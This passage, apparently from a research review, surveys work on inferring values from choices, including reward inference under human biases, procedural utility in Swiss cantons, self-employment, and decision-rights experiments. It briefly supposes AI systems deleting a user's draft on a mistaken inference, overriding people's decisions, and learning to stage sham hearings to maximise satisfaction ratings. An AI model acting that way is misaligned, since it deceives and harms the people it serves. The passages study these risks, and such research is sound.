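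*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a similar result for a fixed bias in how people perceive outcomes, when the observer sees only their actions. It is still an open question whether watching alone could identify a bias that shifts with a person's beliefs. The paper also shows that a learner with confirmation bias, who reinterprets bad results as good ones, can get stuck on an inferior option forever. A cook who explained away each of her failed stews might therefore never find out that the machine was better.

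The tests in the table have limits, since the cook may not trust the proof and a habit might survive both changes. Someone who sincerely values keeping things as they are would also produce the same numbers as someone with a pull toward the default. The tests identify what the cook's choices respond to, but calling that response a mistake requires a further criterion, which philosophers dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the policy already includes what she would do under each test. The tests therefore work only if the list of planners excludes all the others, as it does here.

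### Learning the biases from data

A system might learn people's biases instead of being given a list of them in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating case is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that wrongly attributed this to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

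Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes some assumption necessary, so "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It then tries adding one of two further assumptions, either that the system knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The simulated agents moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how an agent planned, and the system then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. The system was scored on the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the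 inferred rewards.

Averaged over all the agents, the system scored 89.5 percent when it knew some of the rewards and 86.4 percent when it started from a near-optimal planner. Assuming noisy rationality gave 79.7 percent and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0 percent, so learning the biases helped. But the network was an imperfect planner, and with agents that planned perfectly it scored about 87 percent, compared with 98.1 percent for an exact planner.

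When the system learned the planner and the rewards together, without a near-optimal starting point, the score fell to 2.6 percent. Yet it predicted behaviour better, getting 72 percent of moves right on new maps for agents that planned perfectly, against 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. As the theorem allows, it had learned to predict the agents' moves while learning almost nothing about what they wanted.

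The rewards in these experiments depended on the square, not on the move. An agent that liked moving left would have looked biased, because the reward function could not represent that preference. Similarly, a learner that looks for biases will tend to find the cook biased if its reward function leaves out how outcomes are brought about.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a narrower assumption, that a person's values stay the same when their attention shifts. People attend to different things in their first demonstrations than in later ones aimed at a particular feature, so the method fits separate rationality parameters to the two sets but a single reward to both. If the cook behaved differently once someone drew her attention to how long cooking takes, the method would attribute the difference to attention. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is normative in the sense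 Armstrong and Mindermann meant.

### Choosing and being chosen for

Choices are incomplete evidence of what people value, even when nobody is making a mistake. The economists Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky call this the Non-Comparability Problem in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024, revised 2025). It arises because the act of choosing can bring guilt, pride, anxiety or the pleasure of deciding for oneself. The same option may therefore differ for a person depending on whether she or someone else chooses it.

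Their example, taken from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, is a woman called Norma who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish at heart, and fervently wishes that someone else would decide for her and give her all the money.

Suppose the sum is $10. Having all of it is worth 10 to Norma and having half is worth 5, but guilt subtracts 6 if she takes it all when she could have shared. When she chooses, sharing is worth 5 and taking everything is worth 4, so she shares. If someone simply handed her the whole sum, it would be worth 10.

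Grace, unlike Norma, feels no guilt but likes equality. Half the money is worth 11 to Grace and all of it is worth 10. Sharing scores 1 more than keeping everything, as it does for Norma, so the logistic rule predicts the same choices from both women. But if someone else were dividing the money, Grace would want an equal split and Norma would want all of it for herself.

In general, let X be the set of available options, x the option chosen, and U(X, x) how well off the person is. Her choices reveal that the option she picks from X has the highest U among the options in X. Now add any function W(X) that depends only on the set:

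Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

Every option in X gains the same amount, so the ranking within X and every choice from it stay the same. But the comparison between two sets can change by any amount. For example, Grace's utility is Norma's plus a W of 6 whenever sharing is possible. We therefore can't tell from a person's choices whether she is better off with one set of options than with another, or with choosing for herself than with having someone choose for her.

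An example in Bernheim and colleagues' earlier draft treats the value of an option as the sum of how much a person enjoys it and how virtuous it seems to her. Her choices reveal only the sum. Sharing is worth 11 to both Norma and Grace, but Norma's total is 5 for enjoyment and 6 for virtue, while Grace's is all enjoyment.

### Choices about choices

Suppose we offer Norma the chance to hand the decision to somebody who will certainly give her everything. She feels the same guilt if she accepts, because she could have kept the decision and shared. Handing it over is worth 4 to her and sharing is worth 5, so she turns the offer down.

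Economists who study such offers usually assume that the feelings arise only at the final step. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for this assumption, since if choosing a dish can make someone anxious, choosing the restaurant probably can too. They also prove that no data on the same choices could test it.

With two stages, the proof runs as follows. Let M₁ be the final menu and M₂ the collection of menus from which the person picks it. Her utility is

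u(x) + π₁(x, M₁) + π₂(M₁, M₂)

where u is the value of the item itself and each π is the feeling that comes from choosing at that stage, which is zero if there is only one thing to choose. Now replace u with any other function ũ, and adjust the feelings to compensate:

π̃₁ = π₁ + u(x) − ũ(x) + f₁(M₁)

π̃₂ = π₂ − f₁(M₁) + f₂(M₂)

We can keep the feelings at zero when there is nothing to choose by setting f₁ equal to ũ(x) − u(x) for a menu that contains only x, and f₂ equal to f₁(M₁) for a collection that contains only M₁. The new total utility is then the old one plus f₂(M₂). The person starts with M₂ and never chooses it, so this extra term changes none of her choices. Yet ũ could be any function, and it alone determines which item she would want someone to assign to her. A third stage would only move the extra term up a level.

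The argument also applies to other features of the process, such as how someone presents the information. It is also a reason for caution about experiments on decision rights, because they measure what people will give up to keep a choice.

### The experiment

Bernheim and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2021 and analysed 2,740 of them, including 2,365 in the main version of the study. Each participant divided money with a partner under different procedures:

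- In seven dictator games, the participant chose between a more equal split and a less equal one. The first gave the participant $2 and the partner between $0.50 and $2. The second gave the participant between $2.50 and $4 and the partner nothing.
- In eight computer choices, a computer assigned one of the same splits, and the partner knew that the participant was not responsible.
- In four opt-out games, which about half the participants played, they could take between $3 and $5 and leave without the partner ever learning of the game.

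After each decision, participants rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each option brought or would bring. The share who chose the more equal split was lowest, at 32 percent, when that split gave the partner only $0.50, and highest, at 83 percent, when the less equal split gained the participant only $0.50.

The proposed solution combines these ratings with choices:

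1. Collect ratings of the feelings that go with each option.
2. Use choices in the dictator games to estimate how much weight people give to each feeling.
3. Collect the same ratings when the computer decides, and apply the same weights.
4. Convert the result into dollars, using cases in which the computer gave the participant money and the partner nothing.

The weights have to come from choices because a word like "happiness" already gives some feelings more weight than others. Suppose a man rates his hunger at 3 and his energy at 6, where higher is better. He might report a happiness of 4 and a satisfaction of 5 merely because "happiness" suggests a full stomach and "satisfaction" suggests energy. In the experiment, guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction helped predict choices even after Bernheim and colleagues accounted for happiness and overall satisfaction.

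| Comparison | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less equal split: computer assigns it, instead of participant choosing it | $1.03 | $0.88 to $1.19 |
| More equal split: computer assigns it, instead of participant choosing it | $0.37 | $0.24 to $0.50 |
| Leaving the game with a sum, instead of staying and openly keeping the same sum | $1.15 | $0.97 to $1.34 |
| Choosing the more equal split with no way out, instead of with one | $0.42 | $0.21 to $0.62 |

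Whichever split they got, participants were better off when the computer chose it than when they did, and the difference was larger for the selfish split. Their choices made the more equal split look $0.80 better, relative to the selfish one, than it was when the computer assigned it. Someone who copied those choices would therefore overestimate how much participants wanted others to impose equality.

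Part of this was probably because people didn't know the alternative. A quarter of participants in the main version also saw what the computer could have picked instead. For them, the advantage of having the computer assign the more equal split fell to $0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the less equal split, it was still $0.76.

The opt-out games show that people's choices about whether to face a choice can be misleading. In one game, participants could split $4 equally or keep it all. Their willingness to leave implied that playing was worth $4.11 to them, but the ratings implied $5.01 when they could not leave. The gap was about as large in a second game and negligible in a third. The option to leave made sharing less rewarding, and taking that option felt worse than simply receiving the money.

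These are small sums, but surveys in 2025 suggest that the problem extends to larger decisions. In one, Bernheim and colleagues asked about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings from 10 to 30 percent, to help people with self-control. Of 482 respondents, 44.0 percent said they would be better off if they chose the higher penalty themselves, and 19.3 percent said they would be better off if the government imposed it. People wanted to make the choice themselves, the opposite of the result in the dictator games, but the comparison is less clean because some may simply distrust the government.

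### What the ratings can and cannot add

If the cook thinks the machine's stew is worse, someone can test this by serving it to her and asking her to rate it. Bernheim and colleagues' method doesn't require her to have predicted her reaction correctly, because her choices show what she wants, given the feelings she expected, and the later ratings record the feelings she had. In their data, asking for ratings before the choice instead of after made little difference.

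The method assumes that a feeling carries the same weight whoever makes the decision. In a test across two kinds of choice, weights from the opt-out games predicted choices in the dictator games almost perfectly. But when the computer decides, there is no choice to predict, so the most important step, applying the weights to that case, has no direct test. Still, this assumption seems milder than treating choices about choices as free of emotion.

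A deeper limitation is that the method counts only mental states, so it treats something as affecting a person's welfare only if she becomes aware of it. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious and cite Nozick's experience machine. Suppose someone secretly replaces the cook's stew with a machine-made one every evening, and she never finds out. Her ratings would be the same as if the family had eaten her own stew, so the method would find no loss. If she cares about having really made the meal, the method has missed that preference.

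### Acting on someone's behalf

A system that learned from Norma's choices and then took over her decisions would split the money equally, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident. Asking her whether she wants to delegate gives her another choice about choices, and her answer could also have more than one explanation. A user who says no may enjoy deciding or feel obliged to, and one who says yes may feel relieved or guilty.

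Armstrong and Mindermann show that in the usual framework, if a system has a person's reward function and models her as an imperfect planner, overriding her decisions increases expected reward. They admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination. A term for self-determination would be much like W(X) and could be positive or negative, since participants did better when the computer decided for them, but survey respondents mostly wanted to choose their own penalties.

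Suppose a system could pick dinners that are 1 unit better for a cook than the ones she picks herself. If deciding is worth 2 units to her, she loses 1 unit overall when the system takes over. If deciding is instead a burden of 2 units, she gains 3. Her past choices of dinner would be the same in both cases.

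## Field data: well-being under different procedures

If researchers cannot tell from people's choices whether one procedure leaves them better off than another, they can ask people how satisfied they are. Suppose two towns end up with the same bus timetable, one after a vote and the other by order of the transport office. If the residents are otherwise alike and those who voted report higher satisfaction, the extra satisfaction probably comes from the vote itself, which would make it procedural utility.

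Real towns are harder to compare. Happier people may have moved to the town that votes, or people in one town may be more willing to say they are satisfied. The vote may have improved the timetable in ways nobody recorded. Residents may also like the vote only because it suggests that the town will listen to them again when it sets the fares.

### Voting rights in the Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote on a law or on new spending. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, scored each canton from 1 to 6. A canton scored higher if campaigners needed fewer signatures, had longer to collect them, and could demand a vote on smaller sums. Geneva scored lowest (1.75) and Basel-Landschaft highest (5.69). They matched these scores with interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which 6,124 residents rated their satisfaction with life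 on a ten-point scale.

Cantons with stronger rights may also be better governed. To separate the two effects, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreign residents. Both groups live with the results of the ballots, but only citizens may vote in them.

| Average life satisfaction | Weak rights | Strong rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.176 | 8.402 | 0.226 |
| Foreign residents | 7.625 | 7.602 | −0.023 |
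| Gap between the groups | 0.551 | 0.800 | 0.249 |

If better government raises everyone's satisfaction equally, it cannot widen the gap between the groups. Frey and Stutzer therefore read the extra 0.249 points as procedural utility. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.01 to 0.51.

They then adjusted for age, health, income, employment, the canton's language and other factors. Each extra point on the index went with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied, but only 1.0 points among foreigners. They attribute the 1.0 points to better results and the other 2.3, about two thirds of the total, to procedural utility. Between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft, the difference in procedural utility amounts to 9.1 points. They note that this is more than the 6.5-point gap between the highest and lowest income bands. However,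 the second-highest band was 9.3 points above the lowest, so it would be fairer to say that procedural utility matters about as much as income. The difference between citizens and foreigners again fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Having the rights seemed to matter more than using them. Satisfaction had no clear relation to turnout, and among cantons with similar rights it was slightly lower where there were more ballots. People may value being able to intervene even if they rarely do. But Frey and Stutzer add that voters and non-voters could be equally satisfied if people who enjoy voting vote and the rest stay at home. The lack of a relation with turnout therefore doesn't prove that voting brings no satisfaction.

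### Policy and language as rival explanations

Selection is a fairly small problem here because the law largely determines who is a citizen, although foreigners who qualify can decide whether to apply. The assumption that both groups get the same results is harder to accept. Frey and Stutzer argue that federal law sets nearly all the economic restrictions on foreigners, and that earlier research found little sign of Swiss majorities using ballots against minorities. But a policy can suit citizens better without discriminating against anyone, since direct democracy is supposed to bring policy closer to what voters want and foreigners aren't voters. If citizens want quiet Sundays and foreigners want the shops open, a more responsive canton will please citizens more, and the calculation will count this as procedural utility.

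*Enfranchising Foreigners* (2019) examined 35 cantonal referendums on whether to let foreigners vote, and found that perceived cultural and economic threats made citizens less willing to allow it.

Language is probably the most serious problem. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer Swiss data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language, and no effect within language groups. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) used a 2006 survey of 5,565 people. In none of its 12 models with cantonal controls did direct democracy have a substantial positive effect on life satisfaction.

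German-speaking cantons tend to have strong rights, and French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weak ones. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter put the correlation between rights and language at 0.82, so language accounts for about two thirds of the variation in rights. With only 26 cantons, this makes it hard to estimate the effect of rights separately from that of language.

Frey and Stutzer adjusted for the canton's language, and comparing citizens with foreigners removes anything that affects both groups equally, but the comparison does not remove a habit that only one group has. Suppose people raised in German-speaking Switzerland report higher satisfaction than people raised in French-speaking Switzerland, even when their lives are no better. Most foreigners grew up elsewhere and would not share the habit. Citizens would then score higher in the cantons with strong rights and foreigners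 would not, which is the pattern in the table.

The 2011 study tested the average effect of democratic rights, not the gap between citizens and foreigners, so it doesn't settle this. One of its findings is awkward for Frey and Stutzer, though. Foreigners were 0.43 points less satisfied with their lives than citizens but 0.46 points more satisfied with Swiss democracy, which is odd if exclusion from it is part of what makes them less happy. Foreigners in one canton, Jura, could also vote by the time of the original interviews, so comparing citizens with foreigners did not fully separate people with voting rights from people without them.

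Procedures may still affect how people feel about politics. In Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter's data, going from one ballot a year to twelve was associated with a rise of 0.4 to 0.5 points in satisfaction with democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10. This time, using the rights mattered more than having them. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that politics plays a secondary role in most people's lives. If so, life satisfaction is an insensitive measure of whether people care about how they are governed.

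Flèche (2015), in *Distaste for Centralization*, studied Swiss reforms that centralised local government. Life satisfaction fell as a result, which Flèche considers consistent with procedural utility. Reforms are better evidence than differences between cantons, since a reform changes who decides without changing anyone's language. But a reform may also change the decisions themselves, so the problem of unmeasured results remains.

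### Being one's own boss

Employees take orders and the self-employed mostly don't, though both may do similar jobs. *Being Independent Is a Great Thing* (Frey and Benz, 2003) compared the two groups' job satisfaction in three countries, adjusting for income, working hours, age, sex, education, occupation, industry and time in the job.

| | West Germany | United Kingdom | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
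| People | 11,700 | 13,380 | 3,431 |
| Years | 1984–2000 | 1991–1999 | 1999 |
| Scale | 0–10 | 1–7 | 0–10 |
| Advantage of the self-employed, unadjusted | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Advantage after adjustment | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Adjusted advantage, in standard deviations | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

These effects are small but consistent, and the published version (Benz and Frey, 2008) reaches the same conclusion. The self-employed often understate their income, which could distort the adjustment, but leaving out income and hours made little difference.

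Because cheerful people might be more likely to start businesses, Frey and Benz followed the same people over time, which also cancels out any lasting habit of giving high or low answers. People were more satisfied in their self-employed years, by 0.11 points in West Germany and 0.16 in Britain. Those who became and remained self-employed gained about 0.4 points in both countries. Employees who moved once to a new firm gained only 0.14 points in West Germany and 0.07 in Britain, so the novelty of a new job cannot explain the whole gain.

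People who gave up self-employment, however, did not become less satisfied, and if anything became slightly more satisfied. This suggests that independence suits only some people, who tend to stay self-employed. If so, the higher average satisfaction of the self-employed is a poor guide to what a contented employee would gain by becoming self-employed.

East Germany came closer to an experiment. The communist state had severely restricted self-employment, which rose from about 2 percent of the workforce in 1989 to about 7 percent by 1993. East Germans who became self-employed in 1990 were about 1.5 points more satisfied with their work than employees, after adjusting for how satisfied they remembered being with life in 1985. That is a very large effect, but the reported percentages imply that it is based on only about two dozen people. They had also chosen to start businesses, and 1990 was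 an exceptional year. The advantage was smaller in later years but never disappeared.

Frey and Benz attribute the greater satisfaction of the self-employed to freedom from hierarchy. In support of this, employees in larger firms were less satisfied in all three countries. Adjusting for firm size reduced the advantage of the self-employed by a sixth in Germany, half in Britain and more than half in Switzerland, as expected if part of it came from avoiding large hierarchies. People who supervised others were also more satisfied, but this did not explain the advantage of the self-employed.

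Frey and Benz also tried to rule out unmeasured results, such as job security, as the explanation. The advantage grew when they adjusted for British workers' satisfaction with their security and hours, but almost vanished when they adjusted instead for satisfaction with "the actual work itself" and with being able to use their initiative. They call this strong evidence that procedures are responsible.

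The evidence seems weaker than that. Being satisfied with the actual work is very close to being satisfied with the job, so adjusting for it would remove almost any difference in job satisfaction between two groups of workers, whatever the cause. The self-employed may also have more interesting tasks. A plumber who likes choosing her own jobs has a process preference, but one who likes restoring old bathrooms might be just as happy if a boss assigned her that work. Later research on whether the self-employed are happier in general has produced inconsistent results.

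### Litigants who accept or reject an award

Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied whether litigants accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial, a decision with money at stake. In some American federal lawsuits over injuries and contracts, the court sends the parties to an arbitrator first.

Litigants' perception of the procedure's fairness predicted acceptance better than the award did, whether the award was measured by its actual size or by the litigants' opinion of it. Companies relied on fairness about as much as individuals did. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on fair procedures, reports that in nine states combined, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance, compared with 0.20 for the size of the award.

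Frey and colleagues present this as a leading example of procedural utility, but a litigant who cared only about money might behave the same way. Suppose an arbitrator awards her $20,000 and a trial would cost her $5,000. If the hearing was fair, she expects a jury to award about the same, which would leave her with $15,000, so she accepts. If the arbitrator ignored a medical report that she thinks is worth another $15,000, she expects $35,000 from a jury, or $30,000 after costs, so she goes to trial. Her decision depends on the fairness of the hearing because she uses it to predict whether a jury would award more.

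Litigants' opinions of the result can also affect how fair they judge the procedure to be. Lind and colleagues found that much or all of the effect of those opinions passed through judgments of fairness. People who liked their award presumably found it easier to call the procedure fair, so the 0.47 may partly reflect their feelings about the money.

An episode in New Jersey is harder to explain by money alone. In the 1980s the state introduced compulsory but non-binding arbitration for car accident claims of up to $15,000 to relieve its courts. According to MacCoun, the share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 percent because many people held out for a hearing. The average case took longer. When researchers asked why they held out, litigants rated telling their side of the story above winning and saving costs. Lind similarly reports in *The Perception of Justice* that litigants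 viewed trials and arbitration hearings more favourably than settlement conferences.

### Fair treatment as a sign

Lind and colleagues explain their result with what they call a fairness heuristic. People who let someone else decide for them often can't tell whether that person can be trusted, so they use the fairness of the procedure as a guide. If so, a fair hearing would be valuable partly for what it suggests about the future.

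If having a say were valuable only as a sign of whether the person in charge could be trusted, it would stop mattering once people knew that. MacCoun describes experiments that tested this. Having a say mattered less to participants who already knew, but it rarely stopped mattering altogether.

A survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs supports the same conclusion. How their employer treated them during the dismissal was the strongest correlate of whether they sued, ahead of how much money they expected to win. Since they no longer worked there, they had little reason to care what the treatment implied about how the employer would act in future. But they might have taken rudeness as a sign that the dismissal itself was unlawful, so even this evidence isn't decisive.

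People in most disputes probably have both kinds of motive. *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice* (Shapiro and Brett, 1993) studied people who took grievances to mediation or arbitration. Instrumental concerns helped explain how fair they found the procedure, except when they had won.

Respectful treatment can also signal a person's standing in a group. Frey and colleagues count the resulting satisfaction as procedural utility, because being a respected member is one of the needs in their definition. But if an employee values a consultation only because it shows respect, a sincere apology for not consulting her might do nearly as well, whereas it won't if she wants to influence the decision.

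A procedure can also seem to give people a say when it doesn't. MacCoun recounts a case in which the lawyers had agreed a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom, seated her in the witness chair and let her tell her story. She then accepted the settlement. Her answers to a satisfaction survey might have been much like those of someone whose testimony had affected the result. A system trained to maximise such ratings could learn to stage hearings instead of giving people a say.

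### What people would give up

Well-being data can show that satisfaction correlates with certain procedures, and the self-employment studies do this fairly well. It is much harder to infer how much a procedure is worth to someone, partly because its value depends on the result. MacCoun cites a review of 45 studies in which fair procedures typically mattered more when people did badly than when they did well. *Satisfaction With Democracy* finds a similar pattern in politics. Direct democracy was not generally associated with more satisfied citizens, but it narrowed the gap in satisfaction between supporters of an election's winners and supporters of its losers.

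Satisfaction scores also don't provide a sensible exchange rate between procedures and money. In Frey and Benz's West German estimates, self-employment has the same effect on job satisfaction as a 69 percent rise in income. The same calculation gives a 31-fold rise for Britain and a rise of more than 4,000-fold for Switzerland. Hardly anyone would turn down thirty times their income to stay self-employed. The British and Swiss figures are implausibly large because income had little effect on job satisfaction in those countries once the estimates accounted for occupation and the other factors. People want money mainly for their lives outside work, and might keep a job they dislike to earn it.

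Frey and Benz cite research by the economist Hamilton showing that the self-employed accept lower earnings in exchange for independence. This is closer to the evidence one would want, because these people gave up income. But some of them may have expected to earn more than they did.

People's views of a procedure can also change once they know the result. In a study that MacCoun describes, participants who had not yet learned the outcome preferred the procedures that seemed likely to serve their interests. Afterwards they judged procedures by how well they had been treated. The later view may be a way of accepting the result, or it may correct an exaggerated idea of how much people care about winning. Satisfaction surveys can't show which view a person would endorse on reflection, because respondents don't have to choose between a better procedure and a better result.

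## Laboratory experiments: what people give up for one procedure over another

Experimenters can measure how much people value a procedure by offering them money to accept a different one. Suppose two sealed envelopes each have a 50 percent chance of containing $20, and a participant can pick one herself or let a stranger pick for her. Her expected winnings are $10 either way, so if she cares only about money, any payment should persuade her to let the stranger pick. If she refuses until the payment reaches $1, picking the envelope herself is worth $1 to her, or 10 percent of her expected winnings.

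The hard part is making sure she believes the payoffs are equal. She may think she is lucky, suspect that the stranger is careless, or misunderstand the offer. In each case she would hold out for money even if she didn't care about the procedure.

### Authority over a project

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to make a decision themselves, apart from its results. Participants played ten delegation games in pairs. One player, the principal, began with authority over a project and could pass that authority to the other, the agent.

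In the experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020), either the principal or the agent ends up in charge of a project. That person picks one of two versions of the project and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. In one game, success with the principal's favourite version earns her 180 points and the agent 140, and success with the agent's favourite reverses these amounts. If the project fails, each gets 100. The person in charge also loses 0.01 points times the effort squared.

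If the principal keeps control and chooses effort e, she expects to earn

100 + 0.8e − 0.01e²

Her expected payoff is highest at an effort of 40, where it is 116 points. If she instead hands control to an agent who picks his own favourite and an effort of m, he pays for the effort and she expects 100 + 0.4m points, which is also 116 when m is 40.

The principal sets a minimum effort for delegation, and the agent makes the decision only if the effort he has chosen reaches it. He doesn't know the minimum when he chooses, so setting it high can't make him work harder. A principal who cares only about her average earnings should therefore set it at 40. If she sets it at 60, she turns down an agent with an effort of 50, who would have earned her 120.

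A high minimum might still reflect a dislike of risk or a concern for what the agent earns. Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's decisions into two lotteries. One had the payoffs and probabilities she would face if she kept control, and the other had those she would face if an agent only just met her minimum. Each lottery also paid a second participant what the agent would have received. Later, when there was nobody to delegate to, she stated the smallest sure sum she would accept in place of each lottery. A computer then drew a random sum. She received that sum if it was at least as large as her answer and played the lottery if it was smaller, so it was in her interest to answer honestly.

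When she had authority, she set the minimum at the point where keeping control and delegating were equally attractive. If she values the delegation lottery more highly once authority is no longer involved, the difference is what authority was worth to her:

value of authority = (V_delegation − V_control) / V_control

Here each V is the sure sum she stated. A principal who cares only about average earnings in the lotteries but sets a minimum of 60 would state sums of 124 and 116, so authority is worth about 7 percent to her. Actual participants valued it at about 17 percent on average, and a large majority valued authority for its own sake.

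A misunderstanding could produce the same result. Someone who treated the minimum as an opening demand in a negotiation would set it too high, and her mistake would appear in the formula's result as a preference for authority. Mistakes in pricing the lotteries matter less, because they probably affect both prices similarly.

Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original instructions and software, and found no significant difference between their individual participants and the original ones. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the same instructions could have misled people both times.

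Buffat and colleagues also had pairs of participants act jointly as principal and discuss their decisions by chat. On average, pairs valued authority about as much as individuals did. But among pairs that communicated well and agreed, its value was often not significantly different from zero, while among pairs in conflict it was about five times as high. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, in which case part of the 17 percent was confusion. Pairs in conflict may also have cared more about control to begin with. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers sorted the pairs by how their discussions went.

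*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) found a premium on decision rights in both France and Japan and tried to separate three motives for it: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect.

### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, tested self-reliance more directly, with a quiz. Participants previewed logic questions for 15 seconds each, then estimated how likely they were to answer their own questions correctly and how likely a partner was to answer his. They then chose one bet from each of several pairs. In each pair, one bet paid $20 if the participant answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly. The screen displayed the participant's own estimates during the choice.

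If a participant thinks she has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and her partner has a 55 percent chance, betting on herself costs her $1 on average. Given their beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they had wanted only money. They did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings as a result. Careless clicking can't explain this, since it would have moved the share towards 50 percent.

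Without the estimates, an observer could easily mistake this preference for overconfidence. A system that assumed the participant wanted only money would infer from her bet that she thought her own chance was at least 55 percent. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and asking for beliefs separately solves much of it.

These estimates may not be entirely accurate, however. To reward honest estimates, the experimenters sometimes paid participants according to their own answer to a question and sometimes according to a random draw. A higher estimate made it more likely that payment would depend on the participant's own answer, so someone who preferred relying on herself to relying on chance might exaggerate. Her later bets on herself would then look like good ways to make money, and the experiment would understate the premium.

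In an earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported that the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to depend on their partner. They also tested whether people bet on themselves because they knew less about the partner. Some participants saw how confident the partner was, how he had scored on an earlier quiz and how often other people had answered his question correctly, but this made little difference to the premium.

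Another group saw only the questions and never estimated any probabilities. They bet on themselves more often. Owens and colleagues take this as a sign that people are reluctant to give up money when the numbers are in front of them, but it could equally be overconfidence, which this version of the experiment didn't measure.

### Paying for a choice that makes no difference

Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing when another person picks for her, whatever she believes about that person. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) used this to design a simpler test in *Choosing (not) to choose*, and ran it online with 1,422 people.

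Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A had a 75 percent chance of paying 1,600 points and otherwise paid 600. Lottery B had a 50 percent chance of paying a larger prize and otherwise also paid 600. A program changed the larger prize after each choice to find the amount at which the participant was indifferent between the lotteries, and it checked whether her choices were consistent. With the prize set at that amount, she then decided ten times whether to choose between the lotteries herself or let another participant choose for her. She sometimes had to give up points to make the choice herself and sometimes earned a bonus for doing so.

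On average, people would give up 67 points to choose, or 5 percent of lottery A's average payout. A later version of the experiment replaced the other participant with a coin toss.

| | Another person chooses | A coin chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Average price people would pay to choose | 67 points | 33 points |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 22.1% |
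| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Average price among the most consistent people | 76 points | 15 points |

Given the consistency checks, confusion is unlikely to explain the whole premium. About half the participants were highly consistent, and they would pay slightly more than average to choose. Participants who were at least moderately consistent could still have gained at most about 1 percent of the lottery's value by choosing. The 743 participants who kept the choice and then had to make it split almost evenly between the lotteries, as indifferent people would.

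Habit is harder to rule out. Choosing for oneself is usually sensible, because other people don't know one's tastes, and a participant might follow that rule without noticing that it gained her nothing here. But a coin flip isn't based on her tastes either, so habit should have made people pay about as much to avoid the coin as to avoid another person's choice. Instead, the amount they paid fell by half, and among the most consistent people it was no longer significantly above zero. Many people seem to object specifically to another person deciding for them. However, Freundt and colleagues didn't assign people to the two versions at random, which weakens the comparison. They ran the coin version in 2023, more than a year after the other.

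This result is hard to reconcile with the finding from France and Japan that independence from others was not a significant motive. The difference may be due to the tasks. The person in charge does the work in the delegation game, so self-reliance plays a larger role there than in a choice between two lotteries, which takes no effort or skill.

Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* found a preference for choosing in large samples from nine countries, but its strength differed greatly between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity. Standard questionnaires may be a poor substitute for an experiment, though. In Freundt and colleagues' data, the amount people would pay to choose was not significantly related to their scores on five common measures of autonomy and control.

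### When people give up the choice

There is a limit to how much pay people will give up for free choice. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) had 108 students play a card game under two imaginary managers. One let them pick a deck of cards, and the other ordered them to take a particular deck. The students then imagined playing again and chose between job offers from the two managers. The manager who allowed free choice always offered less pay.

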